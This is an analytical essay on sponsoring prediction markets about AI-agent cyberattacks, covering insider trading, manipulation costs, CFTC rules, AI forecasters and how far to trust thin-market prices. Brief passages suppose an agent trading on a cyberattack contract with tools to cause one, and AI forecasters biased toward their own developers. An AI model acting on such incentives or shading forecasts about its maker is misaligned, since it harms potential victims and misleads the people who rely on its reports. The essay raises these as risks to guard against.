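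The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, warns in its June 2026 proposal *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* that contracts on intelligence operations could lead foreign spies to target people with security clearances for information they can trade on. A rival lab or a hostile government could approach AI testers for the same reason.

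A lab tester's knowledge would be much more useful to the public than a prizewinner's name. Banks that learned of bad test results could start on their defences years early. But the tester profits only by buying before other people find out, so until they have finished buying, they have a reason to keep quiet about a danger they ought to report. For a funder who cares about safety, this delay matters more than unfairness to the other traders.

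Insiders have less temptation to abuse small markets because they can win little. In January 2026 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, abruptly ended a briefing just before the 65-minute mark that Kalshi traders had bet on, and many people suspected her of trading on it. Astral Codex Ten cites a defence of Leavitt that she could have won only about $4,000, which probably isn't enough to risk such a job for. The sponsor would need a b of about $57,000 to offer the tester an expected $4,000. Most sponsored markets will be smaller than that, so they will corrupt few lab employees, but their prices will also reflect little of what those employees know. The exception is somebody who knows that an attack has already begun, because they can win almost the sponsor's whole maximum loss.

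In the United States, CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and manipulation, including the misuse of confidential information in breach of an existing duty of trust. A lab employee who trades on secret test results would normally be breaching such a duty, but an independent researcher who reaches the same conclusion from public papers would not. Security consultants and evaluators would need to check whether their contracts impose one.

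Enforcement is getting easier on American exchanges. When CFTC chairman Selig (2026) testified to Congress in April, he attached a speech by the agency's enforcement director on insider trading in prediction markets. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's (2026) *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

A sponsor should ask the exchange to bar staff of the AI developers concerned, and anyone else who owes those developers confidentiality, from trading. This loses information. If only one lab's employees can know the answer, the remaining traders can only guess, which counts against a contract under the CFTC's June proposal. This is a problem for questions about the timing of a lab's next release, but less so for the sample question, because much of the relevant knowledge lies outside the labs.

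### What it costs to buy a false price

Many people might want a misleading price on the sample question. A company selling defences would like it high, and an AI developer facing a licensing law would like it low. Their chances of success depend on whether other traders correct the price.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus for pushing the price up. The final prices were no less accurate than without the bonus. The other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade. But those traders were paid to sit in the same room and trade, and a neglected market may not have traders ready to respond.

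For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi moved the prices of 817 Manifold markets at random and tracked the effects hourly. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Traders who correct prices on Manifold earn only play money, but many of its markets are as thinly traded as a sponsored market on AI risk is likely to be. A sponsor could provide an outside source by publishing a panel's estimate beside the price, so that traders can check sudden moves against it.

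A third study, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), simulated a trader with much more money than anyone else. This "whale" and 100 well-informed traders bet on an election over 100 rounds, and the whale always overvalued the contract by ten percentage points. The study varied the whale's share of all the money in steps of ten percentage points and ran 100 simulations for each share. The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. The well-informed traders earned more when the whale was present because they could bet against its mistake.

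Their algebra gives a simple rule for the size of the error once the price has settled:

error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation.

If traders with 40% of the money value a contract ten points too high, the price is four points too high. A manipulator can also trade on a higher valuation than they believe. Suppose the right price for the sample question is 5 cents and the other traders have $20,000 between them. A manipulator who brings $5,000 has 20% of the money. If they trade as though the chance were 50%, which is 45 points too high, they add nine points and the price settles at 14 cents. Moving the price that far in a market where the other traders have $20 million would take $5 million.

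Smart and colleagues also let their traders copy the market price instead of relying on their own information. A little copying hardly affected how fast the price recovered from a whale with 30% of the money, but traders who only copied made the price swing back and forth and recover more slowly. All the simulated traders paid attention in every round, and in most versions of the model they received new evidence each time. But few people will look at the sample question every day, and hardly any evidence about 2032 arrives in a normal week.

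Traders may not correct a manipulated price in the sponsor's LMSR because they could earn more by keeping their money in a bank. A manipulator who moves the price from 5% to 15% loses $1,112 if there is no attack, which is cheap for a headline about traders tripling the odds of a catastrophe. A trader who is sure that 5% was right can push the price back by spending $10,986 on NO shares. That trader makes $1,112 if there is no attack, and the expected profit is $507, given the 5% chance of one. Over five years at 4% interest, the same $10,986 would earn about $2,380 in a bank.

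So a trader who could correct the price would do better to ignore the manipulation, unless they expect to sell early or the exchange pays interest. They also can't be sure that it is manipulation, because a tester trading on bad results would cause the same sudden jump to 15 cents. The more people suspect insider trading, the longer a false price can last.

Regular correction makes manipulation expensive. If traders restored the price every week and the manipulator pushed it up again each time, this would cost the manipulator about $58,000 over a year with no attack. A sponsor could hire two or three forecasters to investigate large price moves with no obvious cause, and give them money to trade with.

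Limiting how much money each person can bet can hinder traders who correct a price more than those who manipulate it. Smart and colleagues would consider such limits where exchanges can enforce them, and point out that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits, such as PredictIt's $3,500 per market. On the sample question, though, a $3,500 limit would stop the corrector, who needs $10,986, but not the manipulator, who needs $1,112. It would take four correctors to undo one manipulator's trades. A limit on the number of contracts would affect both equally, because each buys about 12,100.

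A large bet may also reflect what the trader believes. In 2024 a French trader's $45 million of bets on Donald Trump temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket, and many people took this for manipulation. The bets paid off when Trump won.

### Betting on harm you can cause

A trader who can cause the event that resolves a market YES can collect nearly all of the sponsor's maximum loss, which is about $30,000 with b at $10,000. Thieves took more than 200,000 times as much from Binance in October, so the market adds almost no motive for a comparable theft. An attacker who wants to profit by trading can also bet against the victim's shares in a far larger market.

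The answer changes if the market grows or the harm becomes easier to cause. Suppose a donor puts $1 million at risk on the same question. An attacker could then make almost $1 million, about as much as AlphaRaccoon did. That still wouldn't justify an elaborate attack on a bank, but it might tempt a lab employee who could leave an agent's restrictions switched off and pass it off as a mistake. The threshold counts losses to victims, which can be enormous even when the attacker gains nothing directly. A person who can do $100 million of damage with a few days' work may have no way to make money from it except by betting on the market.

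Traders can also profit by failing to act. An incident responder who holds YES contracts profits if an attack spreads past the threshold, and so has a reason to respond slowly. Holders of NO contracts have the opposite incentive.

An event is easiest to cause when one person controls it. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out five words that people had bet he might say. He presumably did it for fun, since the market was worth about $50,000 and he is worth about $10 billion, and he later called it trolling. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the CFTC has since warned exchanges about manipulation in bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event. The contract on OpenAI announcing AGI has the same weakness.

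Attackers could also trade to mislead. The June proposal describes someone who buys NO before an attack so that the authorities look elsewhere. Pushing the sample question's price from 5% to 2% would cost the attacker $9,163 if the attack went ahead, which is trivial compared with a multibillion-dollar theft. This works only if defenders relax when the price falls, so they should never treat a low price in a small market as a reason to stand down.

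The CFTC adds that anyone who learns of a specific plot should tell the authorities privately instead of trading on it. This seems right for the sample question too. An investigator who finds criminals preparing an attack can do more good by reporting them than by moving the price ten points, which might also alert the criminals.

### What American law allows

Under American law the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is against the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that breaks federal or state law. Under the agency's stricter 2011 rule, exchanges "shall not list for trading" such contracts, as Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains. In 2024 the CFTC proposed to confirm that all such contracts were banned, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026 (CFTC, 2026).

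On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule that replaces the blanket ban with a two-step test, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). The CFTC first asks whether the event that settles the contract is itself part of a listed activity. If it is, the CFTC then decides whether the contract is against the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication, so February 2027 at the earliest.

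The sample question almost certainly fails the first step. Under its draft rules, it resolves YES only if AI agents enter or disrupt computers without permission, which is a federal crime when people do it. Even if an agent that escapes from a test commits no crime, as a lawyer might argue, the question would also resolve YES if criminals had started the agents. An attack with a political motive could also count as terrorism. In June, the CFTC's examples of terrorism included a cyberattack by a state-sponsored or political group that cuts off New York's electricity for more than a day.

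It would probably fail the second step too. In June the CFTC considered contracts involving federal crimes "highly likely" to be against the public interest, except those on general crime rates over time. It worried that such contracts could pay criminals, inspire imitators and expose investigations. The $100 million incident question has the same problem.

Other questions should be easier to list. The table applies the June proposal, whose definition of "involve" the final rule keeps.

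| Question | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| AI agents cause a $10 billion or $100 million attack | Involves a crime, so the CFTC would probably block it |
| An agent takes over a test network in an official test | Outside the list, because the owner has agreed to it |
| Ten banks report that they can restore their systems in 48 hours | Outside the list |
| The United States requires licences for hacking agents | Outside the list, and the CFTC sees a use for contracts on new laws |
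| A court convicts somebody of an attack using AI agents | Outside the list, because a verdict is a lawful act |
| Total reported losses from cybercrime exceed a stated amount in a year | Involves crime, but may pass as a general rate |

The last two are closest to the original subject, but both are imperfect. A conviction may come years after the attack, and an escaped agent may leave nobody to convict. Total losses include every kind of cybercrime, most of which may have nothing to do with AI agents. Naming an official agency as the source doesn't solve the problem either, because the CFTC counted the electricity example as terrorism even though it required a federal agency to say who was responsible.

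An exchange that is unsure whether a contract is allowed can ask the CFTC for approval before listing it. Otherwise, the exchange certifies the contract itself and waits to see whether the agency objects. The June proposal gave the CFTC ten days after listing to begin a review and 90 days to complete it. The exchange could suggest changes to the contract by day 30, and trading could continue if the CFTC had issued no order by day 90. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the final rule also has a 90-day process. Shaw's *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (2026) accuses the agency of misapplying the law and creating red tape for itself. The procedure mostly helps sponsors because it gives the exchange a chance to fix a borderline question before losing it.

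The subsidy may require a filing with the CFTC. Law360's *CFTC Flags Lapses In Event Contract Filings On Incentives* reports that CFTC staff have found a growing number of deficiencies in exchanges' applications to run incentive programmes on event contracts. Gayed reports that on 3 December the agency also proposed restrictions on "risk-free" trading bonuses. A sponsor should settle both points with the exchange before announcing any rewards.

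Offshore exchanges have listed contracts that American ones would not. Polymarket built up its markets on war and geopolitics while it was offshore, though by January 2026 it was moving into the United States. The CFTC accepts that banning a popular contract may send traders abroad, where the agency has less oversight, and counts this as a reason against a ban. But on an offshore exchange that uses cryptocurrency, a sponsor may never find out who collected the subsidy, so on the sample question it could unknowingly pay the attacker. An American sponsor would also need legal advice before paying for a contract that American exchanges can't list.

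Play money avoids most of these problems. Nobody can turn a correct bet on Manifold into a large sum of cash, so traders have little incentive to leak secrets or cause an attack, and the CFTC's rules are about financial contracts. But professionals also have little reason to take part, and the field experiment shows how long a false price can last on Manifold. A sponsor could put the incident question there, pay a few people to watch it, and spend the rest of the money on a regulated market on the official test of AI agents.

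## Using AI forecasters as traders or instead of a market

The specialist in the first section could expect to earn $20 from a month's study of the sample question. An AI forecaster can research a question in five minutes for about $8, so it could afford to trade in markets that no professional would bother with. It might also make the market unnecessary, since a funder can buy the forecast directly.

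### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general language models, like the one behind ChatGPT, inside a program that takes them through the steps of researching a question. Metaculus runs 65 simple ones for comparison. Each generally searches the internet, runs the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits a combination of the five forecasts. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to NO, and one that leads to YES.

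Commercial systems do more. Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, discards old or irrelevant results, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander asked a FutureSearch system whether Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. For $8, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

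Developers can also train a model on questions that have already resolved. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy outcomes as one of the main difficulties. If a die lands on six, training on that result rewards a model that gave six a 100% chance and penalises one that correctly gave it a one-in-six chance. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) got better results by training small models to match the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest yes-or-no questions. One of these models came closer to the prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that is now long outdated. This kind of training needs reliable market prices, which neglected questions don't have.

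### How good they are now

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The latest evidence is Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. A gap of 0.26 points means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 0.3% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which means the bots' probabilities were about 18% lower. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking. In the spring tournament, the bots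 did better than the professionals on numerical questions and slightly worse on yes-or-no questions, the type most contracts use, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with Cassi's in the lead. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. The institute acknowledged the weakness and planned a new human round for autumn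 2026.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the platform's price for those questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score that price would earn on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecast on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
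| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters did do significantly better. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but people had singled out Cassi's system because it was already top of the same leaderboard.

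*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the leading models, though Vaticinus is a forecasting firm with its own interest in the subject. A funder with a neglected question has no good market price to start from, so the Metaculus results are more relevant, because those bots could search the web but could not see the professionals' forecasts. The 51.5 looks alarming for such a funder, but it comes from simple models that lack the search tools of the tournament entries.

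An older test, KalshiBench, seems to show much worse performance. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. All five were overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than always forecasting the average frequency of YES. The models had no search tool, and newer models have since superseded all five.

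The worst result, from GPT-5.2, also seems partly due to a misinterpreted prompt. The model was supposed to give its confidence that the answer was YES, but it probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose. It gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, yet its accuracy shows that it must have answered NO to most of them. Under this interpretation, it was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, which is still overconfident but far less so than the published calibration error suggests.

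### AI agents as traders

A market needs a much smaller subsidy when research is cheap. In the earlier LMSR example, b had to be about $48,900 for a trader to recover $1,000 in research costs. If an AI forecaster could find the same information for less, b could shrink in proportion.

| Cost of the research | b needed | Most the sponsor can lose if YES | Cost of pushing the price from 5 to 9.5 cents |
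|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $48,900 | $146,491 | $2,373 |
| $100 | $4,890 | $14,649 | $237 |
| $8 | $391 | $1,171 | $19 |

Even if the research is almost free, a sponsor shouldn't cut the subsidy that far. The market would have so little depth that anyone with $19 could nearly double the published risk, as the last column shows.

One forecast also isn't enough for a five-year question. A forecast every week until 2032 would cost about $2,080. For the sponsor's expected payout to cover that, b would have to be about $10,500, even if a single AI trader collected the entire payout. Competing traders would have to share it. Even with cheap research, traders would still bear the cost of tying up money until 2032.

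AI agents trading with real money have had widely varying results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and all six lost money. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and no human overruled their decisions.

| Model | Return on Kalshi |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% |
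| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% |

Newer models have superseded all of these. The losses reflect trading costs as well as bad forecasts. The six models made 2,916 trades and lost about $5 per trade, in markets where the spread was often 2 to 5 cents. Models that did more research did no better. On Polymarket, where the same models could choose their own markets from 9 February, the average loss was smaller, at 1.1%, but they made only 481 trades there and one model made none.

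At the other extreme, the founder of Preseen told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the claim, and it may well be true, but people whose bots lost everything are less likely to found a company and talk about it. The founder didn't expect to repeat that return, because the AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

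That competition could help a sponsor, because once the easy profits on sport and interest rates are gone, a subsidised market on AI risk becomes more attractive to developers whose bots can check hundreds of markets a week. A sponsor could also recruit bots by giving several developers a trading account and letting them keep the profits. The sponsor should copy Prediction Arena's restrictions, which capped each position at 15% of the account and allowed the agents only web search, notes and trading. An agent told to maximise profit on a cyberattack contract should not have the tools to carry out a cyberattack.

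### Asking an AI instead

In the Asterisk article, Dan Schwarz argues that chatbots could satisfy the demand for forecasts that prediction markets have failed to meet. Schwarz runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so would benefit if readers agreed. In Schwarz's view, people want to see an explanation and ask follow-up questions as well as get a probability, and they ask about things that no contract could settle. An AI can answer without waiting for traders, and its customers avoid disputes over resolution and losses to insiders. Schwarz expects readers to prefer Claude's answer to a Polymarket price even when the answer is less accurate.

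Replacing the market with an AI forecaster is especially attractive for policy questions. Conditional prices can mislead about a licensing law's effects, but a funder can ask an AI directly how much the law would reduce the risk. Astral Codex Ten makes this point, but concedes that nobody can properly grade the answer afterwards.

A cheap forecast also makes a market worth less. In the banks' example, if an AI could match the expert panel for $8, the most the banks should pay for a market would fall from $1 million to about $400,000.

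Schwarz still sees a role for markets because many decisions depend on information that everyone knows everyone else has seen. News organisations quote market prices, and large sums of money make a forecast newsworthy. If ten banks each ask a chatbot in private, they may get ten different answers and have no reason to trust one another's. An AI company could publish a single forecast for them all, but the banks would have to trust the company.

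Markets also provide a benchmark for AI forecasters. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object that trading profits depend on timing and bet size as well as forecasting skill. They propose that AI agents submit sealed probabilities on Polymarket questions and reveal them after a deadline. An agent's score is the market's squared error minus the agent's own. If the market price implies 60%, the agent submits 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the price scores zero. According to the abstract, the April 2026 paper's results are simulated and live results will follow, so the paper offers a good scoring method but no evidence yet about current models.

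The strongest reason to keep a market is that some traders may have private knowledge. An AI forecaster that can read 212 public sources still has no access to an insurer's claims files or an incident responder's notes. A market can draw on some of that knowledge, though not on what lab employees know if the exchange bars them from trading. If nearly all the relevant evidence is public, the AI forecast is probably the better purchase.

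### Where AI risk questions are hardest

Similar models tend to make similar mistakes. After the spring tournament, Metaculus surveyed the bot makers, and the ten highest-placed respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the average of ten bots would be as accurate as that of about 1.2 independent ones, and the average of a hundred would be barely more accurate.

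The Metaculus results fit this pattern. In spring, the best bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Much larger teams did worse, probably because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind. A market full of AI traders could therefore have a narrow spread and plenty of depth but a price that reflects one model's forecast. For the same reason, the close agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen about colds is weak evidence. A sponsor would do better to recruit a few good forecasters built on different companies' models.

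Copying is also more dangerous in a small market. Suppose a manipulator raises the sample question's price from 5% to 15%. An AI trader that gives equal weight to its own estimate of 5% and to the price will estimate 10%, so half of the false increase will remain until it checks the price again. If other forecasters then cite the price, the price will seem to have independent support. The sponsor should require an AI forecaster to record its estimate before it sees the price. This is practical, since ForecastBench already tests its own models both with and without the price, but the forecaster's searches would also have to exclude pages that quote the price.

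Few relevant questions have resolved, so it is hard to tell whether a forecaster is any good at them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved predictions. Skill is even harder to detect on unlikely events. If the true chance is always 5%, a forecaster who says 5% beats one who says 10% by an average of only 0.0025 in squared error. Telling them apart would take about 600 independent questions at 5% significance and 80% power. There have not been 600 questions about large attacks by AI agents, and a forecaster who predicts petrol prices well may not predict such attacks well.

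Alexander ran into this problem after asking about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's movement is working for such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved accurate. He admitted that rejecting the first forecast that conflicted with his views was "a bad look". His doubt about the forecasts is reasonable, because AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. His discomfort is also reasonable, because almost any unwelcome forecast about AI can be dismissed by calling the question unusual.

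Finally, a model may have to answer forecasting questions about its own maker. The spring tournament included questions on whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether the American government would list Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May (it did). On the sample question, a developer has a commercial interest in a low estimate, and training a model to speak carefully about its maker could unintentionally lower the estimate.

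A sponsor can check for this by asking models from several developers about each developer. Suppose an OpenAI model gives a 4% chance of a serious incident at OpenAI and 8% at Anthropic, while an Anthropic model gives the reverse. At least one of them is wrong, and the pattern suggests that both are biased towards their own developers. If all the models give the same answers, the sponsor can rule out that kind of bias, but the models could still all be underestimating the risk from AI in general.

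## Judging how far to trust the price

Suppose a sponsored market on the sample question has been open for six months and its page shows 9%. (As before, every figure for this market is invented.) The 9% comes from the last trade, eleven days ago, when somebody bought 20 contracts for $1.80. Sellers have since lowered their prices, and the order book now looks like this:

| Offers to buy YES | Offers to sell YES |
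|---|---|
| 3,000 contracts at 4 cents | 1,500 contracts at 7 cents |
| 6,000 contracts at 3 cents | 2,500 contracts at 8 cents |
| 10,000 contracts at 2 cents | 4,000 contracts at 10 cents |
| | 5,000 contracts at 14 cents |

### Reading a thin market

The midpoint is 5.5%, which is a better estimate than 9% but easy to distort. Anyone could raise it to 6.5% by bidding 6 cents each for ten contracts, a total of 60 cents. The average price of a large trade is a safer guide. Buying 4,000 YES contracts would cost $305, or 7.6 cents each, and selling 4,000 would bring in $150, or 3.75 cents each. These prices support a range of roughly 4% to 8%.

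How far to trust the price also depends on the cost of pushing it to a level that would change a decision, such as the banks' 10%. Someone could buy every contract on sale at 10 cents or less for $705, then bid 6 cents for 100 more. The best bid would then be 6 cents and the best offer 14 cents, so the midpoint would reach 10% for a total of $711. Pushing the price down takes far more money. To leave 2 cents as the best bid, a trader would have to sell 9,000 YES contracts by putting up $8,700 for the equivalent NO contracts.

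As on other long contracts, a price that is too high is likely to last longer than one that is too low, because traders have less reason to correct it. With the same order book, a trader who knew the true chance was 15% could buy everything on sale for $1,405 and expect to gain $545. A trader who knew it was 2% would have to tie up $8,700 until 2032 for an expected gain of $120.

Even an obvious error can last if traders have trouble getting money into the market. In early February 2021, Polymarket's price implied a 6% chance that Donald Trump, who had left office the month before, would be president again by 31 March. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes an attempt to bet against this. Buying the necessary cryptocurrency through Polymarket's app failed, and money sent by another route had not arrived two days later.

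The number of traders matters too, but a simple count can mislead. Say 23 accounts have traded the sample question, of which one made 40% of the trades by value, two made 20% each, and the other twenty made 1% each. Squaring the shares, adding them up and dividing 1 by the total gives the equivalent number of equal-sized traders:

1 / (0.4² + 2 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.01²) = 4.1.

Even that count may be too high, because one person can hold several accounts and several bots can run on the same model. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades on Polymarket. It excludes purchases by 18% of the accounts as possible wash trading, because those accounts traded mostly with a few partners. These purchases made up only 4% of the money, so excluding them changes the number of traders more than the volume.

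It also helps to know when somebody last traded on real information. No exchange labels such trades, but a reader can look for a price change that followed relevant news and lasted. In this market the last one came seven weeks ago, when a government institute published a hacking test and seven accounts bought YES within a day. Last week a lab released a much stronger agent, and none of the offers changed. This price is therefore stale as Jerfy (2026) defines the term in *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting*, because it stayed put despite public news that should plausibly affect the probability.

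The size of a trade is a poor clue to whether the trader knew anything. Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices were more distorted in trades of more than 100 contracts than in single-contract trades, but found no clear gap in other subjects. An account's track record is a better clue, and Polymarket's trading records are public. According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified a small group of persistently skilled Polymarket traders whose trading was associated with more accurate prices afterwards.

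Linked markets provide another check. Suppose a second contract covers the same kind of attack before 2030, with a best offer to buy at 5 cents, a best offer to sell at 9, and a midpoint of 7%. Any attack before 2030 is also before 2032, so the chance can't be 7% for the shorter period and 5.5% for the longer one. The errors in the two midpoints must add up to at least 1.5 percentage points. The contradiction could last for years because no trader can profit from it, as that would mean buying the longer contract at 7 cents and selling the shorter one at 5.

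The sponsor could publish the result as "4% to 8%, from about four independent traders, not yet reflecting last week's release", and add that $711 would move the midpoint to 10%. The banks mainly need to know whether the range includes 10%. It doesn't, so the market gives them no reason to buy their defence yet. But the new agent released last week is a good reason to have someone investigate before they rely on the range.

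### Whether more trading means better prices

Asterisk tested whether markets with more volume were more accurate, using Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. It started with about 194,000 markets and kept the 6,797 that it considered potentially useful, of which 5,703 had settled. It compared their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with what happened. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the total, those with more volume were more accurate. For shorter markets, it found no statistically significant relationship.

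Asterisk offers two possible reasons for the lack of an effect in short markets. The busiest may cover entertaining subjects that attract poorly informed traders, or a few people may be betting thousands of dollars each, in which case high volume doesn't mean many traders.

The result for longer markets is encouraging for anyone sponsoring a five-year question, but it is only a correlation. Busy markets tend to be on subjects with more reporters, polls and experts, so their prices might be more accurate even without the extra trading. Useful markets also stopped becoming more accurate in early 2025, although the exchanges kept growing. Their accuracy has fallen slightly since then, but the decline is not statistically significant.

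Kalshi's 2021 COVID markets show what can go wrong when few people trade. A contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending 28 December traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved YES. One surprise proves little, since an event correctly priced at 3% happens about once in 33 times, but Asterisk reports several big misses in the series. They weren't independent, because a single new variant can make many unlikely outcomes happen in the same month. A sudden advance in AI could likewise make many AI markets miss at once.

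### How overpriced unlikely events are

In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar. The loss falls to 6.3 cents if each contract counts equally, regardless of volume, and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if contracts are grouped by event and each event counts equally. Buyers did worse on events with many contracts and on those that attracted the most money. The 19.3-cent figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents.

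For someone reading a price as a forecast, the error in the probability matters more than the loss per dollar. For all these purchases together, that error was 0.23 percentage points. The 19.3% loss was therefore 0.23 cents per contract, which implies an average price of about 1.2 cents, so the 19.3% figure mostly describes contracts much cheaper than the sample question. Technology contracts lost about 20% whether the study weighted them by contract or by money, though the money-weighted estimate could be due to chance. A 20% loss would mean that a technology contract priced at 5 cents pays out 4% of the time.

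Le's average correction for distant prices is much larger, lowering 5% to 2.0%, and it varies by subject. The table applies Le's slope for each subject on Kalshi to a price of 5 cents.

| Subject | Implied probability at 5 cents, over a month ahead |
|---|---|
| Politics | 0.6% |
| Sport | 0.6% |
| Weather | 1.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.8% |
| Finance | 2.8% |
| Entertainment | 5.6% |

The table has no row for AI, and nobody knows which of these subjects a cyberattack by AI agents most resembles. Le left out prices below 5 cents, so the table is at the very edge of the data. About half the variation in the slopes behind these corrections is estimation noise. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that even within one subject, combining different waiting times can hide errors in opposite directions.

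A sponsor could still use the average correction to lower the bottom of the published range. The correction reduces 4% to about 1.5%, so the range for the sample question becomes 1.5% to 8%. The top should stay the same, because forecasters have more often given estimates that were too low on questions about AI.

### The record on AI questions

In August 2021, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by the end of June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition harder to fool.

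The forecasters had some excuse, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed and Hypermind's website limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who faced no such limit. The 50.3% result was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for the 2026 MATH score.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what later happened on four AI benchmarks, and the experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from AI to hydrogen prices, the two groups were about equally accurate. In both groups, individuals and the median forecast failed to beat a formula that simply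 extended the current trend. Extending a trend is easy, so anyone reading a price on an AI capability question should do it first.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks. The median was almost exactly right on difficult mathematics but 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills and is the benchmark closest to the sample question.

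Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt |
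| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
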